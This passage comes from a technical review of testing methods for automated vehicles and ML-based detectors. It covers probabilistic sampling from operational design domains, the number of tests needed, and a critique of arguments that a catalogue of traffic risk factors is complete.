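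Both teams also depended on a vocabulary that people had prepared. Jian and colleagues built theirs from OpenDRIVE, OpenSCENARIO and ISO 34504. They split 5,897 recorded scenarios into 104,608 segments, which the vocabulary reduced to 896 different combinations of labels. The team could therefore write reference requirements for each combination instead of each segment.

### Sampling conditions by how often they occur

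An ODD with ten attributes of five values each has almost 10 million combinations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes adding probabilities to an ontology and drawing test cases at random, in proportion to how often each combination occurs. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Grossmann, 2024) presented an earlier version of the method.

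Wiesbrock illustrates the need for this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With four cats for every three dogs, roughly the ratio in Germany, it is 90.7%. Similarly, a pedestrian detector's score depends on the share of test images that show night or rain.

Giving a probability for each of 10 million combinations would be impossible. Wiesbrock asks only for the overall frequency of each value, which takes 50 numbers in this example, and for a description of how the attributes depend on each other. A program then calculates the rest. Suppose that it is cold half the time, that it snows 10% of the time, and that it never snows when it is warm:

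| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| No snow | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Without the dependency, the program would have assumed that it snows on 5% of occasions while it is warm. In this small table, the totals and the rule allow only one solution. With more values there are usually many, and the program chooses the one that fits the described dependency most closely. This choice is an assumption, and if low sun and wet roads occur together more often than the model predicts, the tests will include too few cases of glare.

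Random sampling makes it possible to calculate how many tests are enough. Let p₀ be the highest permitted failure rate and p the rate that the developers expect. With a 5% risk of each kind of wrong verdict (rejecting a good system or accepting a bad one), Wiesbrock's formula becomes

n ≥ (1.645 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(p₀(1 − p₀))))² / (p₀ − p)²

Developers need about 3,130 tests if the permitted rate is 1% and they expect the actual rate to be half that. For a permitted rate of one in a million, they need about 32 million, so Wiesbrock recommends generating the tests by simulation.

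This approach can miss rare dangers. If a combination occurs in one of every 10,000 situations, there is a 73% chance that 3,130 random tests will not include it. An average can also hide a group for which the system works badly. In an example by Wiesbrock, a railway detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, yet its average failure rate is about the permitted rate. The solution is to hold the group or condition constant and sample everything else, but each group or condition then needs its own full set of tests.

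Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a simplified railway with weather, signals and two roads that cross the track. The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary version to produce simulated test cases for an object detector. Wiesbrock reports that, in earlier experiments on a simple example, even rough probabilities gave much better results than combinatorial testing. The method has not yet been thoroughly tested on a concrete AI system or compared with conventional methods.

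City streets would be harder to model. The railway example ignores dependencies between road users, such as drivers slowing down near a level crossing. The method also doesn't allow circular dependencies, such as two drivers reacting to each other at a junction. An object missing from the ontology has no probability, so it can never appear in a sample.

### Do unexplained conflicts become rarer?

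Westhofen and colleagues argue that their ontology can approach completeness through a search of recorded traffic. Engineers search the recordings for conflicts, such as near-collisions. If no known risk factor explains a conflict, they look for a new factor and add it to the ontology. If there are finitely many factors and each leaves traces in the data, unexplained conflicts should become rarer as the ontology grows.

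They support these two premises by a comparison with human driving skills. The argument also needs two further premises, which are the last two in this table:

| Premise | Can data test it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| There are finitely many risk factors | Only indirectly | New factors keep turning up at the same rate as the data grow |
| Each factor leaves a recognisable trace | Yes | Crashes in conditions that the risk measures had rated as harmless |
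| A known factor that is present explains the conflict | Yes | The factor is just as common when there is no conflict |
| Future traffic resembles the recordings | Yes | Unexplained conflicts increase in a new city or after a new kind of vehicle appears |

No set of recordings can refute the premise that the number of factors is finite, because however many factors the recordings reveal, there could be only a few more to find. The premise also offers little assurance on its own, since a million factors would be finite too. Westhofen and colleagues themselves describe city traffic as open, with new kinds of road users and behaviour emerging without notice. A safety case depends on whether engineers find new factors faster than they appear in traffic.

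Whether the premise about traces holds depends on the recording method. Westhofen and colleagues note that a factor can't be analysed if the recording doesn't show it, such as turn signals that aren't visible in the data. A conflict caused by a misleading signal could then look as if two cars simply came too close.

The third premise is the weakest at present. In the drone recordings, the program found about 28 risk factors per road user in each scene. With so many, almost every conflict will involve some known factor, so almost none will be unexplained, however incomplete the catalogue is. To avoid this, engineers would have to count a factor as an explanation only if conflicts are clearly more frequent when it is present. The 16 recordings contain too few conflicts to make this comparison, and Westhofen and colleagues did not measure whether unexplained conflicts became rarer.

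A manufacturer could measure this without assuming that the number of factors is finite. The standard Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next conflict will have a cause nobody has recorded yet, by dividing the number of causes seen exactly once by the number of conflicts. If 1,000 conflicts include 40 causes that each occurred once, the estimate is 4%. If 10,000 conflicts include 50 such causes, it falls to 0.5%, which would support the argument. If it stayed at 4%, the larger catalogue would be no more likely to include the cause of the next conflict.

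The estimate requires people to agree on one main cause for each conflict, and it applies only to traffic like that in the recordings. It also gives every conflict equal weight. If 0.5% of conflicts had unknown causes but were 50 times as likely to be fatal as the others, they would account for about a fifth of the deaths.

In a safety case, a manufacturer could therefore state the estimated rate of unknown causes and where, when and how the underlying data were recorded. The manufacturer could also commit to restricting the ODD if the rate exceeds a set limit.
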